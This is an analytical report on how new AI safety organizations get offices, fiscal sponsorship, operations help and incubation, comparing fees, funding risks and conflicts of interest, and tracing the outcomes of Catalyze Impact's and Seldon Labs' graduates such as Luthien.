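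The research group FAR.AI has a shared office in Berkeley called FAR Labs. Both individuals and organizations can apply, according to FAR.AI's *Programs* page. Constellation, another Berkeley office for AI safety work, had a visiting fellows program in 2025 and took requests from short-term visitors by email.

At the published prices of Mox in San Francisco, a private office for our charity of five would cost $4,000 a month, or $9,600 per person a year. LISA expected its most basic version to cost about the same, roughly $10,000 per researcher, but grants pay for part of LISA. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records $1.65 million in March 2025 alone. For the two researchers with ten months of money, two desks at Mox would add $1,600 a month and shorten their runway to nine months. They might do better with the short free visits that Mox offers staff of partner organizations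 twice a month.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, offers an office together with a grant. In *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, it asks for projects that use AI as their main tool and strongly prefers applicants who will work there in person. The latest round closed on October 31, 2026, and the review takes about three months, so applicants may not hear back until the end of January.

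| Office | Who can join | Cost to members | What it supplies beyond desks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, London | Visiting individuals and member organizations | Not stated | Talks, events, space to run programs |
| FAR Labs, Berkeley | People and organizations working on trustworthy and secure AI | Free for up to four weeks, then priced to cover running costs | Daily lunch and dinner, seminars, a 50-person event space |
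| Constellation, Berkeley | Visiting fellows and short-term visitors | Not stated | A fellows program |
| Mox, San Francisco | Teams in AI safety, governance, climate and other technology | $800 a desk per month; offices from $3,200 for four people | Subsidized meals, a gym, events, space for incubator cohorts |
| Foresight Institute, San Francisco and Berlin | Projects chosen in a grant round | No fee stated | Computing, grants of typically $30,000–100,000 |

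### One hire and several good lunches

Most of the evidence that these offices help comes from testimonials. The most concrete one in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* is from Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, a research startup, who met her first full-time research hire in the office. Apollo Research credits LISA with several research collaborations. BlueDot found last-minute extra teachers there for workshops with the UK government, and a MATS participant took a job with another member organization.

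These stories are believable, and putting a hundred people with similar interests in one building would likely lead to some hires. But members apparently wrote them around the end of 2023, a few months after LISA opened, and LISA used them to raise money. MATS calls the office "highly counterfactual", but both MATS co-directors helped found LISA and sat on its board. None of the testimonials credits LISA with winning a grant.

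LISA also lists five research papers by people who mostly worked there. It selects members partly for their research record, so many of them would have published good papers without the office. A better test would compare teams that got a place with similar teams that LISA turned away for lack of space, and track their hires, joint papers and grants. Neither Impact Ops nor any of the five offices appears to have published such a comparison.

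### What an organization can't outsource

Relying on an agency is safer than relying on a sponsor because the client still has its money if the agency closes. The client's main problem is then finding another bookkeeper before the next payroll. The client can prepare by keeping the administrator passwords and a monthly copy of its accounts.

Changing providers may not spread risk as much as founders expect. SparkWell outsources its bookkeeping to Impact Ops, according to *Announcing SparkWell*, so a project that left SparkWell and hired Impact Ops could end up with the same bookkeepers. The move would be easy, but a staffing crisis at Impact Ops could delay the accounts of a sponsor and dozens of independent organizations in the same month.

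Agencies also give advice that they have no power to carry out. When Impact Ops audited the Forecasting Research Institute, it made recommendations on everything from legal structure to culture. The institute was about to bring in a new operations director who could act on them. In a team where two founders disagree about who is in charge, the same recommendations would probably go unread. 80,000 Hours compares a chief operating officer to a strategy consultant who stays to implement the plan. A fractional chief operating officer works only part of the week, which may be enough to fix a budget process but not to manage a struggling researcher.

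Outsourcing does little to relieve the shortage of experienced managers. Two surveys of AI safety organizations, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, found that senior management and operations jobs were the hardest to fill. 80,000 Hours has a reason to stress the shortage because it wants more people to take these jobs, but the second survey makes the finding more credible. Candidates need management experience and enough knowledge of AI safety to make strategic decisions, and experienced managers rarely have time to acquire that knowledge. Agencies draw on the same small pool of people, and in June 2026 Impact Ops was itself looking for a senior recruiter for its AI safety clients.

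An agency can still ease the shortage of experienced managers. According to 80,000 Hours, narrower jobs such as building HR or IT systems usually require less knowledge of the field, so agencies can fill them with accountants and administrators from anywhere. That frees experienced managers to make decisions about people and priorities. A five-person charity that needs such a manager will still have to recruit one, competing with much larger employers, including at least one AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to 80 within a year.

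## Who pays for these services, and can fees cover the cost?

Fiscal sponsors and agencies need experienced staff too, and they pay those staff mostly from fees charged to organizations that have little money. Incubators can't rely on fees in this way, because most of the founders they help haven't raised any money yet.

### What a sponsor charges

Most fiscal sponsors keep a percentage of a project's money. Ashgro typically takes 5–10% of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size, number of employees and complexity. SparkWell's *Fees* lists a charge of 7% of everything a project raises, with a minimum of $10,000 over the life of the project. Convergence Analysis charges about 7% of what a project spends. It expects a project to spend at least $100,000 a year, so its smallest projects would pay about $7,000 a year.

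None of the three gives a date for its prices. Anti Entropy, the charity that runs SparkWell, also lists the 7% rate in a program description that offers some extra advice free through June 2026, so the rate is probably no older than 2025. Founders may still want to get a written quote.

These rates are fairly low for fiscal sponsorship. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives a typical range of 5–15%. Educopia, a sponsor outside AI safety, charges 15% under Model A and 10% under Model C to projects that join after June 2026. Some sponsors lower the rate as a project brings in more money. Social Good Fund's *Sponsorship Admin Cost* lists a Model A rate that starts at 8% and drops by one point for every $500,000 a project receives in a year. An older listing, Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Rethink Charity*, shows a rate that falls faster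 for a sponsor in effective altruism, from 7% on the first $200,000 to 3.5% on the next $800,000.

| Sponsor | Rate for a Model A or similar project | Fee on $200,000 | Fee on $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5–10% of revenue | $10,000–20,000 | $50,000–100,000 |
| SparkWell | 7% of money raised, at least $10,000 | $14,000 | $70,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | $14,000 | $70,000 |
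| Rethink Charity, from Fiscal Sponsor Directory | 7%, then 3.5% above $200,000 | $14,000 | $42,000 |
| Social Good Fund | 8%, then 7% above $500,000 | $16,000 | $75,000 |
| Educopia | 15% of revenue | $30,000 | $150,000 |

Two sponsors with the same percentage fee can cost different amounts, because some charge on money received and others on money spent. Suppose a team raises $200,000, spends $120,000 and then moves to another charity. At 7%, SparkWell would have deducted $14,000 when the money arrived, while Convergence would have charged $8,400 on the spending. The team's next sponsor might also take a percentage of the remaining money when it comes in. Charging on spending is rare. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023) surveyed 100 US sponsors and found that only 5% did so.

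Founders also need to include the sponsor's fee in their grant application. A team that needs $200,000 has to ask for about $215,000 if the sponsor takes 7%. Some funders object to paying a sponsor's costs when the budget calls them a fee. The word "fee" is misleading under Model A, because the sponsor already owns the money and, as Nonprofit Law Blog explains, is making an internal charge to its own restricted fund. The team never gets a bill it could refuse to pay, so the agreement should set the rate and the conditions for changing it.

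### Is a separate charity cheaper?

For the two researchers with $200,000, a sponsor that charges 7% would cost $14,000. If they founded a charity instead, they would need a bookkeeper. Agency plans for small nonprofits started at around $300 a month in mid-2025, or $3,600 a year. If payroll software, a tax return, insurance and legal setup cost another $8,000 in the first year, the total would be $11,600, which is $2,400 less than the sponsor's fee.

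But the researchers would also have to run the charity. Five hours a week from a researcher paid $70,000 a year would add about $9,000, bringing the annual total to $20,600. Most of these prices are assumptions. On these figures, the charity would be cheaper only if the founders spent less than an hour and a half a week on administration.

Percentage fees rise as a project grows, as the City of Chicago notes, and at $1 million the sponsor's 7% comes to $70,000. The five-person charity in the last section, with a budget of $800,000, needed perhaps $60,000 of agency work a year. If an audit and insurance add $15,000, the two options cost about the same, but the agency's price includes help with hiring, which many sponsors don't offer. A team this size that likes its sponsor should ask for a lower rate before deciding to leave.

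Grantmakers in the Arts reports a much larger saving, citing research by Social Impact Commons that found nonprofits' overhead was 50% lower with a fiscal sponsor than without one. But Social Impact Commons promotes fiscal sponsorship, and a single average doesn't show how savings vary with an organization's size. In the example above, the sponsor saves the smaller team about a third and the larger one almost nothing.

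### Twenty-four projects for five salaries

The same 7% looks much smaller from the sponsor's side. Suppose a sponsor has five staff who cost $100,000 each. It needs $500,000 a year before it pays for software, insurance or its own audit, so its projects have to bring in:

$500,000 ÷ 0.07 = about $7.1 million

That is about 24 projects of $300,000 each. A sponsor that charged 10% would need $5 million, or 17 projects, and one that charged 5% would need $10 million, or 34 projects.

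Many sponsors are much smaller than this. In a survey by Petkeviciute and colleagues, the median sponsor's projects spent about $3.2 million a year in total. A 7% fee on that would pay for two people.

About half of the surveyed sponsors with budgets under $10 million said they didn't recover their costs (the report gives both 48% and 54%). Detailed answers from 39 sponsors of all sizes suggest that the reason is high running costs. Sponsors that fully covered their costs mostly spent less than 10% of project expenses on running the service, while most of those that recovered little or nothing spent more than 20%. The majority fell in between and needed some subsidy. A sponsor that charges 7% therefore has to be unusually efficient or find other funding.

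The survey is decent evidence, but it has some weaknesses. Only 14% of the sponsors invited took part, and nearly half of those that answered either didn't track the full cost of the service or weren't sure. Social Impact Commons, which wrote the report, also wants donors to fund sponsors directly. But sponsors with no report to promote say similar things. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement*, which is for open-source software projects, says its 10% fee "generally does not cover all of the work".

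Ashgro's tax filings give a rough indication of whether fees can cover the cost of these services in AI safety. According to Grantable, its revenue rose from $75,000 in 2022 to $2.1 million in 2023 and $4.2 million in 2024. If nearly all of the 2024 revenue was project money, fees of 5–10% would have been $210,000 to $420,000, enough to pay two to four people $100,000 each. The filing lists the president as working 40 hours a week and shows no pay for him. Ashgro may have paid him another way, such as through another company. If he was a volunteer, the fee was lower than the real cost of the service and might have to rise when he leaves.

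Sponsors can also earn interest on grants that projects haven't spent yet. In the survey, 68% of the sponsors that answered the question kept this interest for their own general operations. Ashgro's net investment income in 2024 was about $26,000, which is about what a 7% fee on $370,000 of grants would bring in. A founder with a large balance could reasonably ask who gets the interest.

Small projects are the hardest to serve at these prices. At a 7% fee, a $50,000 project pays $3,500, which covers 70 hours of staff time at $50 an hour. In those hours the sponsor has to agree on terms, set up payroll, pay bills, report to the funder and include the project in its tax return. A $500,000 project pays ten times as much but rarely creates ten times as much work.

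A sponsor can let large projects subsidize small ones, or it can set a minimum fee. SparkWell's $10,000 minimum increases the cost for any project that raises less than about $143,000, and a project with only $50,000 would pay 20%. The minimum is understandable, since SparkWell also provides monthly check-ins and help with becoming independent, but it makes the service most expensive, relative to their budgets, for teams with the least money and few other sponsors to choose from.

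Fees often can't cover a small sponsor's costs. Modeling Cooperation, one of the outside teams at Convergence, spent $113,600 in 2023, according to Impala. At Convergence's current rate, that would bring in about $8,000, roughly what one employee costs for a month. Sponsorship on this scale can work as a sideline for a research charity that already needs a bookkeeper. SparkWell had only six projects in mid-2025. Even if each had raised $300,000, their fees would have totaled $126,000. SparkWell used a grant from EA Funds to build up the program's resources.

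Agencies can cover their costs with fees more easily because they can price each job separately. Impact Ops' *Lessons learned from two years supporting high impact* reports more than $1 million of income in two years, all from clients except for a startup loan that Impact Ops was working to repay. This is the best evidence that fees can support one of these services, but Impact Ops' clients are mostly larger than a team on its first grant.

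### Why incubators need donors

An incubator spends money on founders before they have funding. It can't charge people who have just left their jobs, and if they start a nonprofit, it can't take equity in return because nonprofits have no shares.

Catalyze Impact's original budget for its 20-person pilot shows where the money goes.

| Item | Planned cost |
|---|---|
| Participants' accommodation in London | $149,000 |
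| Participants' stipends | $146,000 |
| Salaries for a team of four, for eight months | $139,000 |
| Office and venue | $41,000 |
| Participants' travel | $24,000 |
| Team travel and administration | $20,000 |
| Daily lunches in London | $18,000 |
| Guest lecturers | $15,000 |
| Buffer of 15% | $83,000 |
| **Total** | **$635,000** |

The total comes to almost $32,000 per participant. More than half of it would have gone to participants' housing, food, transport and pay. Each team member's pay works out at about $52,000 a year, so Catalyze couldn't have saved much there.

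Charging graduates wouldn't have solved the problem. If the 20 participants had formed ten organizations and each had raised $200,000, a 7% fee would have brought in $140,000, enough to cover only the team's salaries. Each new organization would have paid $14,000, and might have owed its fiscal sponsor another $14,000.

Catalyze therefore needed donors, and it struggled to find them. In 2023 it said it would try to run a smaller program if it could raise at least $260,000. Its adjusted plan was based on about $130,000, half of that minimum. Catalyze may have raised more before the pilot began, so the pilot may have cost more than that.

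Only some of Catalyze's backers are public. The Lightspeed grant program gave it $30,000 in August 2023. Donors on Manifund gave about $16,000, nearly all of it from Ryan Kidd, and Catalyze spent most of that on salaries while it looked for money to run its pilot. It hoped to raise money that would not otherwise have gone to AI safety or effective altruism, and planned to approach wealthy individuals and the UK government. But it was also applying to the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, where its future graduates would probably apply too.

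A for-profit accelerator has more funding options. Seldon Labs had private investors, donated goods or services, and a $53,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the year before its second batch. It raised further money on Manifund through a SAFE, with Manifund as fiscal sponsor. A donor's money goes through Manifund into Seldon itself, a public benefit corporation, rather than directly into the startups Seldon backs. If Seldon does well, the returns go to the donor's balance on Manifund.

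Those bets could take many years to pay off. Suppose Seldon invested $5 million in a batch and still owned 5% of each company after later funding rounds. The companies would have to sell for a combined $100 million for Seldon to recover its $5 million, and most of that would probably come from one or two of them. Seldon needs money for staff and the next batch long before then. Investors make an accelerator less dependent on grants, but it still has to keep fundraising.

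### When everyone has the same funder

A sponsor with 24 paying projects seems to have 24 sources of income. If one foundation supports half of them, it has far fewer.

AI safety services seem to have this problem. Impact Ops names the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Futures as typical major donors to its clients. Ashgro tells people who want examples of its projects to search for its name in SFF's 2025 recommendations.

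Tax filings also show some concentration among funders. Grantable traces $2.9 million in grants to Ashgro in 2023 and 2024, about 70% of it from Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Effective Ventures. Silicon Valley Community Foundation also gave Convergence $320,000 in 2024, according to Grantable, and the Foresight Institute supported both sponsors that year. This evidence is only suggestive, because the filings account for less than half of Ashgro's revenue. A community foundation also passes on money for many donors, so its grants to Ashgro and Convergence may have come from different people.

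If one funder provides half of the $7.1 million that our five-person sponsor handles, and then cuts its giving by half, the sponsor's fees fall by $125,000, more than one salary. Meanwhile, its projects need more help than usual, because some are laying off staff, closing or moving to another charity. A sponsor that charges on incoming money loses the fee as soon as new grants stop, but it may have to run payroll from old grants for another year. Convergence's fees would fall more slowly because it charges on spending, which continues as long as the work does.

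If AI safety donors cut their funding, an incubator could lose its own grant, and its graduates would have trouble raising their first money. Seldon's private investors may give it some protection, because they don't all respond to the same news as those donors.

Many sponsors have little cash in reserve. Petkeviciute and colleagues found that 22% of the sponsors they surveyed had less than a month of cash and another 46% had no more than six months. A young team with ten months of cash would have had a longer runway than at least two-thirds of those sponsors.

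Funders could give sponsors money for reserves, as Social Impact Commons would like, but that would often make sponsors more dependent on those funders. Higher fees seem better to me than they do to most founders. Raising the fee from 7% to 10% on a $200,000 grant costs the team $6,000, or about 12 days of spending at $15,000 a month. The same increase would give a sponsor with $7.1 million of projects another $214,000 a year. The cheapest sponsor may be the one least able to survive a bad year.

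### Advisers who are also donors

Organizations in this field share people as well as money. Kidd gave Catalyze $15,000 while he was its unpaid adviser and sat on the board of the office it hoped to use. He also disclosed that one of Catalyze's three team members, Kay Kozaronek, had participated in MATS.

His disclosures help readers discount his enthusiasm, but they can't fully separate his judgment from his role. He addressed the team's inexperience partly by saying that he and another adviser could help select the applicants, which made his own involvement a reason to make the grant.

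Stan van Wingerden, a member of Catalyze's board, was also chief operating officer of Timaeus. Timaeus later used Ashgro as its sponsor and won support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the funders Catalyze was applying to. Nothing suggests that anyone acted improperly, but a funder who asked people about Catalyze could easily have heard the same good opinion from several people who worked together.

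Seldon's case is similar. Austin Chen of Manifund approved its fundraising project and wrote in the same comment that his team had hosted Seldon's first batch at Mox. Other people still had to decide whether to invest, but Chen was responsible for checking a program he was friendly with. He later started Surplus, which may compete with Seldon for founders.

The usual defense is that AI safety is a small field, so any funder who understands it will know many of the applicants. Kidd's grant supports this. He knew Kozaronek from MATS and had learned there what would-be founders lacked. A stranger would have had only a proposal and some references, and would probably have taken longer to decide. If funders excluded everyone with a connection to an applicant, they would lose many of their best-informed advisers.

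This is a good defense of small, quick grants, where a mistake wastes little money and speed matters, but it is weaker for large ones. Kidd knew one of the three team members fairly well and the other two less so, so even a well-connected grantmaker was partly guessing. Relying on personal knowledge also favors people who have been through the right programs or worked in the right office. A founder in a country with no such office may have an equally good plan but nobody to vouch for it.

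For $15,000, a full public disclosure like Kidd's is probably enough. Before giving several hundred thousand dollars to an incubator or sponsor, a funder should also seek an opinion from someone who has no role there and gains nothing if it succeeds.

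## What became of the organizations that used these services?

A funder who wants evidence from outside this small circle can look at what happened to a program's graduates. Catalyze Impact makes that easier than most programs do because it published six measures of success for its pilot in 2023, before it had recruited anyone. An organization that picks its measures afterward can nearly always find one on which it did well.

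### Six targets and few results

| Target from 2023 | What Catalyze reported after the pilot |
|---|---|
| At least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs take part | No breakdown |
| At least 30% of the organizations each raise over $1 million within a year | Sums for three organizations, the largest nearly $190,000 |
| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading machine learning conferences | Nothing yet; the two years end in early 2027 |
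| Over 80% of graduates would recommend the program | No figure |
| Three in five participants still work with a co-founder from the program four months after it ends | No figure; one founder credits the matching |
| Participants meet, on average, 20 people they would be comfortable asking for a favor | No figure |

Catalyze wrote its report a few months after the program ended in February 2025, which was too early to judge the funding and research targets. It had also set all six of its targets for a $635,000 program and then ran a smaller one. Catalyze surveyed participants but didn't ask whether they would recommend the program or how many useful contacts they had made, which it could have done in their last week.

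The target for recommendations was also badly defined. Catalyze treated "over 80% would recommend it" as equivalent to an average score above 8. If seven of ten graduates gave the program a ten and the other three gave it a four, the average would be 8.2, although only 70% were happy with it.

Catalyze Impact may have met the co-founder target. It named 16 founders across the eleven organizations in the pilot, and nine of them (56%) had a co-founder at the time. Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, each listed alone, later teamed up, which raises the share to 11 of 16, or 69%. However, only people who found each other through the program count toward the target. Netholabs, a company that wants to emulate whole brains, already had working equipment, so its three founders had probably met earlier. If they aren't counted as matches, the share falls to 8 of 16, or half. The list also omits anyone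 who took part and left without an organization, and including them would lower the share further.

The funding target was much less realistic. To reach 30%, four of the eleven organizations had to raise more than $1 million each, but only TamperSec, which makes tamper-proof enclosures, said it could use that much. Netholabs was looking for investors but didn't name a sum. The other nine asked for between $50,000 and $700,000 each, so they would have fallen short of $1 million even if donors had given them everything they asked for. They could have raised a second round within the year, but a new team usually needs results first.

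Catalyze's own donor circle was set up to give $50,000 to $300,000 per organization, so the $1 million target didn't match the support on offer. Missing that target is not a fair reason to call the pilot a failure, but the first small grants don't show that the founders were on their way to reaching it.

### First money

Catalyze reported early fundraising totals for three graduates that it chose as promising examples. Luthien, which built tools to keep AI systems under control, had raised nearly $190,000 of the $500,000 it wanted. Coordinal Research, Mehta and Thibodeau's joint organization, had raised $110,000. Before they joined forces, Mehta had asked for $100,000 and Thibodeau for $400,000. Wiser Human, which tests whether AI agents can get around the safeguards meant to contain them, had raised $15,000 of the $400,000 it wanted.

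Luthien and Coordinal had enough money to work for some months, but Wiser Human's $15,000 would cover only one month for the imaginary team in the first section. Francesca Gomez, one of Wiser Human's two founders, still thought the program had been worthwhile, partly because the materials they produced there became the basis for larger grant applications. Catalyze's report doesn't say whether those applications succeeded.

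Because Catalyze picked the examples, the typical graduate may have raised less. A few could have raised more, especially the for-profit companies, which might have found investors outside the donor circle.

### Eleven months saved

Catalyze most often repeats the result that participants estimated the program had sped up their path to founding an organization by about 11 months on average. This is a large claim for a pilot that lasted about three months.

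Catalyze Impact later worded this slightly differently, writing in a September 2025 job advertisement that the program had either made the organization possible or accelerated it by an average of 11 months. Founders who would never have started without the program have no number of months to report, and Catalyze doesn't explain whether it left them out of the average or entered a very high number for them.

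It doesn't give the number of answers or their spread either, and both matter in a group this small. If four founders said three months and a fifth said 43, the average would be 11 months, even though most had saved only three.

Catalyze also asked participants to compare the program with what they would otherwise have done. After the online phase, 66% said it had been at least three times as valuable, and after the London phase, 85% did. The London phase might have been better, but participants and Catalyze had both decided who would continue to it, so many of the less satisfied people had probably left. For example, if 13 of 20 people were enthusiastic after the first phase and five of the other seven dropped out, 13 of the remaining 15, or 87%, would be enthusiastic without anyone having changed their mind.

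The founders who gave testimonials liked the program. Mehta wrote that he couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without it, and Jai Dhyani, Luthien's founder, said he had arrived with no idea how to build a company or a nonprofit. These statements deserve some weight because they are specific and come from people who had quit other work to take part. But founders who are about to ask the organizers' contacts for money have a reason to praise the program, and they can only guess what they would have done without it.

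### The pilot organizations in late 2026

| Organization | Work | Status | Money raised | People named | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luthien | Tools for controlling AI systems | Apparently closed by July 2026 | At least $320,000 | Two founders | November 2026 |
| Lyra Research (Mehta) | Automated safety research | Merged into Coordinal; later status unknown | $110,000 for Coordinal | Two founders at Coordinal | 2025 |
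| Thibodeau's unnamed company | Automated safety research | Merged into Coordinal; later status unknown | See Lyra Research | See Lyra Research | 2025 |
| Wiser Human | Tests of safeguards | Unknown | $15,000 | Two founders | 2025 |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for staff of AI companies | Unknown; may have changed its plan | Seed funding, no sum given | Two founders | 2025 |
| TamperSec | Secure hardware | Unknown | No sum given | One founder | Early 2025 |
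| Netholabs | Brain emulation | Unknown | No sum given | Three founders | Early 2025 |
| More Light | Protection for whistleblowers | Unknown | No sum given | One founder | Early 2025 |
| Live Theory | New methods for safety research | Unknown | No sum given | One founder, about four people involved | Early 2025 |
| Anchor Research | Tests of long-running AI agents | Unknown | No sum given | One founder | Early 2025 |
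| Aintelope | Safety mechanisms copied from biology | Unknown | No sum given | Two founders | Early 2025 |

"Unknown" in this table means that the latest evidence dates from 2025, not that somebody looked for the organization and found it gone. A small research group can work for a year without updating its website, and More Light, which protects people from retaliation, has good reasons to keep quiet.

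The pilot produced ten organizations, counting Coordinal as one. One has apparently closed and the current state of the other nine is unknown, so the share still operating could be anywhere from zero to 90%. That range is too wide to support a claim that survival was high or low. Catalyze could narrow it a lot by writing to 16 people.

Mehta's and Thibodeau's projects almost certainly became Coordinal, a nonprofit with the same purpose. Catalyze doesn't say what happened to Thibodeau's public benefit corporation as a legal entity, but it now calls him a "previous founder".

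This was one of the best things the program did. Two people with nearly the same idea ended up working together instead of competing for the same grants and engineers. It would appear in a survival count as the loss of one organization out of eleven.

The AI Leadership Collective is harder to follow. Its founders, Cecilia Callas and Rupi Sureshkumar, planned a fellowship for 25 employees of leading AI companies and wanted $264,000 for the first six months. In a testimonial for Catalyze, Callas later wrote that she and her co-founder had secured seed funding for an AI safety communications project. They may have changed the organization's plan, or dropped the organization and started another. Young organizations often make such changes, which are hard to record in a table with one row per name.

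### Luthien, from first grant to post-mortem

Luthien has the fullest public record of any graduate, and any assessment of it depends heavily on when it is made. Dhyani, who had worked on software and AI at Meta and Amazon, wanted to start with low-stakes problems, such as coding assistants that occasionally misbehave, and learn from real users how to control more dangerous systems.

Dhyani's Manifund fundraising page, *Luthien*, reports about $187,000 raised in the previous 12 months. This must be roughly the sum that Catalyze credits to its donor circle. About 80% of it, $150,000, was a one-time grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, intended to get Luthien started and encourage other donors. The rest came from individuals who gave around $5,000 to $20,000 each. Ryan Kidd, the Catalyze adviser, seems to have been one of Luthien's early donors, since Austin Chen of Manifund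 asked on the page why Kidd had made the grant.

Dhyani worked alone at first. Early in 2025 he thought another $5,000 would make him fairly confident about hiring a second person, mostly because it would show that he could raise money without spending much time on it. In May, after working through a year of budgets, he wanted another $100,000 before hiring one developer and $225,000 before hiring two. A new colleague would take several months to become useful, and he didn't want to run out of money before the product reached any users.

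In May 2025 Luthien was still waiting for the IRS to approve it as a charity, and Dhyani was applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose form asked for proof of that approval. Manifund agreed to act as fiscal sponsor if necessary, for 5% of the grant. The fund told him he could apply while the approval was pending, and according to a later version of the page, it gave him a $30,000 Speculation Grant. The IRS still hadn't decided in early 2026.

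Luthien received more money through Manifund, including a single donation of $125,000 in late 2025. The transactions on Dhyani's profile add up to $170,470 for Luthien. The $150,000 seed grant was separate, because it had already arrived when the Manifund page showed a much smaller total. Luthien therefore raised at least $320,000, or around $350,000 if the Speculation Grant was also separate. That is a good result for a new organization, but it's about a third of Catalyze's $1 million target.

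Scott Wofford joined as co-founder at some point, according to UW CoMotion's *Luthien*, a University of Washington listing. The pair then won a place in Seldon Lab's second batch, which required a for-profit company. In early 2026 Luthien announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. The founders said that grants moved more slowly than the market for coding agents and that they needed to ship products quickly. They discussed the unspent grant money with each donor separately.

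They also tried to protect the mission. The new charter let an outside body elect one director, but the founders postponed that appointment without setting a deadline. They planned to keep control through shares that carried seven times the normal votes. This would have stopped investors from taking over, but the mission would still have depended on the founders staying committed to it.

Seldon Lab listed Luthien among the startups due to pitch at its demo day on April 16, 2026. By about July, readers on Manifund were discussing a Luthien post-mortem. In Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*, Dhyani calls Luthien his previous project and says his new one is operating on about $30,000 left over from Luthien. He doesn't mention Wofford, who could have continued some of the work alone because the software was open source.

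Luthien seems to have lasted about 17 months after Catalyze's program. If it spent its known grants evenly over that time, it spent $17,000 to $19,000 a month, so the last $30,000 would have kept it going for less than two months. This leaves out anything Seldon or other investors put in. Money was probably short, but that doesn't prove Luthien closed because of it. When Dhyani first asked for donations, he thought the most likely causes of failure were that the drawbacks of control tools might outweigh their benefits for users, or that everyday uses might teach too little about dangerous ones.

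In February 2026, one year after Catalyze's program, Luthien would have counted as a survivor, with two founders, more than $300,000 in grants and a place in an accelerator. By August it would probably have counted as closed. Catalyze and Seldon have both reported on their graduates after a few months, and reports that early will miss most closures of this kind.

Dhyani stayed in the field. He and his partner, Crystal Stellwagen, run Separatrix, which studies how to make cooperation with humans the better strategy for AI systems. It operates under a Seattle nonprofit that Dhyani leads, so he had moved from a company back to a charity within about six months. He says his experience at Luthien motivated much of the new research.

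By November 2026, Separatrix had received about $205,000 through Manifund, including one donation of $150,000. The pair want at least $160,000 a year for their two salaries, which they put at more than 90% of the budget, so the money should last a little over a year. Luthien's founder was evidently still able to raise money after Luthien ended, though perhaps from donors who had not followed it.

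Luthien counts against Catalyze if the goal was to create lasting organizations, but Dhyani is an example of success if it was to turn an engineer into someone who can raise money and run a small safety group. Catalyze can't take all the credit for his success, because he had already done AI safety research through MATS before he joined the program.

### $10 million from Seldon's first batch

Seldon's graduates have raised far more. While recruiting for its second batch, Seldon Labs said that the companies in its first had together raised over $10 million and signed contracts with Anthropic and xAI. It named Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, "and others". It did not mention DeepResponse, which was also in the first batch, there or in the invitation to its April 2026 demo day.

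All these claims come from Seldon, which gives no separate total for each company. If the four companies raised equal shares of the $10 million, each would have $2.5 million, enough to employ a small team for a couple of years. But one company could have raised $8.5 million and the other three $500,000 each, in which case the total would be a poor guide to what a typical founder can expect.

The total also doesn't show whether the companies kept growing. Seldon reported "over $10 million" before the second batch started and "$10M+" near its end. Both figures are minimums, so the companies may have raised nothing in between, or several million. Seldon hasn't published staff numbers either. The demo day invitation included a chance to meet the first batch, which suggests that at least some of the founders were still at work in April 2026, but not which ones.

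The contracts are a more encouraging sign than the investment, because customers pay for something they want to use now rather than for a chance of future profit. Seldon doesn't disclose the size of these contracts, though, and a $20,000 pilot would also count as one.

Charbel-Raphael Segerie, a commenter on Seldon's Manifund page, asked what would have happened to these companies without the program. Esben Kran, Seldon's co-founder, replied that besides the blocked investor and the advice on products and hiring, the program had brought at least $565,000 of direct investment to the companies' funding rounds. He also said that it had led to Workshop Labs' successful round, and that the company had reported this independently.

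Readers often see Seldon's $10 million total first, but its co-founder, Kran, claims direct responsibility for only $565,000 of it, less than 6%, plus whatever Workshop Labs raised. These amounts may overlap, because some of the $565,000 could have gone into Workshop Labs' round. Kran deserves credit for giving a number, but didn't give the size of that round or link to the company's own account.

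The figure is also hard to reconcile with Seldon's early website, which offered $500,000 to $1 million per company. That would have been at least $2 million for four companies. Seldon may have invested less than it advertised, or Kran may have counted only money from outside investors Seldon had introduced.

He also argued that Seldon's effect seemed "radically higher" than that of a similar nonprofit accelerator, because the companies it helps will have larger effects on the world. This assumes that larger companies reduce risk more. That may be true of a company that sells security tools to AI labs, but raising money doesn't show that a company reduces risk more, and Kran had already listed changes of business model among the ways Seldon helped.

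The difference in funding between Seldon ($10 million) and Catalyze ($315,000 across its three early examples) is not a good reason to rank Seldon higher. Investors put in more money than donors do because they expect a share of the company, which they hope to sell for much more. Seldon also chose its first companies by invitation, while Catalyze took several people who had little more than a plan.

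The second batch is too recent to judge. Six teams finished it, and one of them, Luthien, seems to have closed within about three months of the demo day. One early closure among six startups isn't unusual, and no comparable information is public about the other five.

### Four projects that Rethink Priorities hosted

Sponsored projects have a better record, at least among the best known. Rethink Priorities lists seven projects it sponsored in 2023, four of which worked mainly on AI or closely related questions.

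| Project | When it left | Latest known form | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | No date given | Public benefit corporation, announced in January 2026, with a nonprofit alongside | Open Philanthropy among its funders; no sums given |
| Epoch | No date given | Independent | Not given |
| Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) | By April 2024 | Independent nonprofit | Growing to 15–20 staff or more in June 2026 |
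| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) | Unknown | Sponsored project in late 2023 | Not given |

ERA has the clearest history. In 2023 it was an eight-week summer fellowship in Cambridge for people who wanted to research existential risks. Its founder, Nandini Shiralkar, said that having a sponsor let the team put on 34 events and give every fellow weekly one-to-one support instead of "juggling operational hassles". By April 2024, Rethink Priorities described it as an independent nonprofit. Two years later, it was recruiting a director of operations for a much larger team, so it had taken over the work its sponsor used to do and could pay someone to do it.

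Epoch, which studies trends in AI and forecasts their effects, grew while it was a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said Epoch couldn't have managed its recent hiring rounds without the sponsor, which he said had freed hundreds of hours. A few hundred hours is about two or three months of one person's work. That much time matters to a research group trying to grow, but it wouldn't decide whether the group survived.

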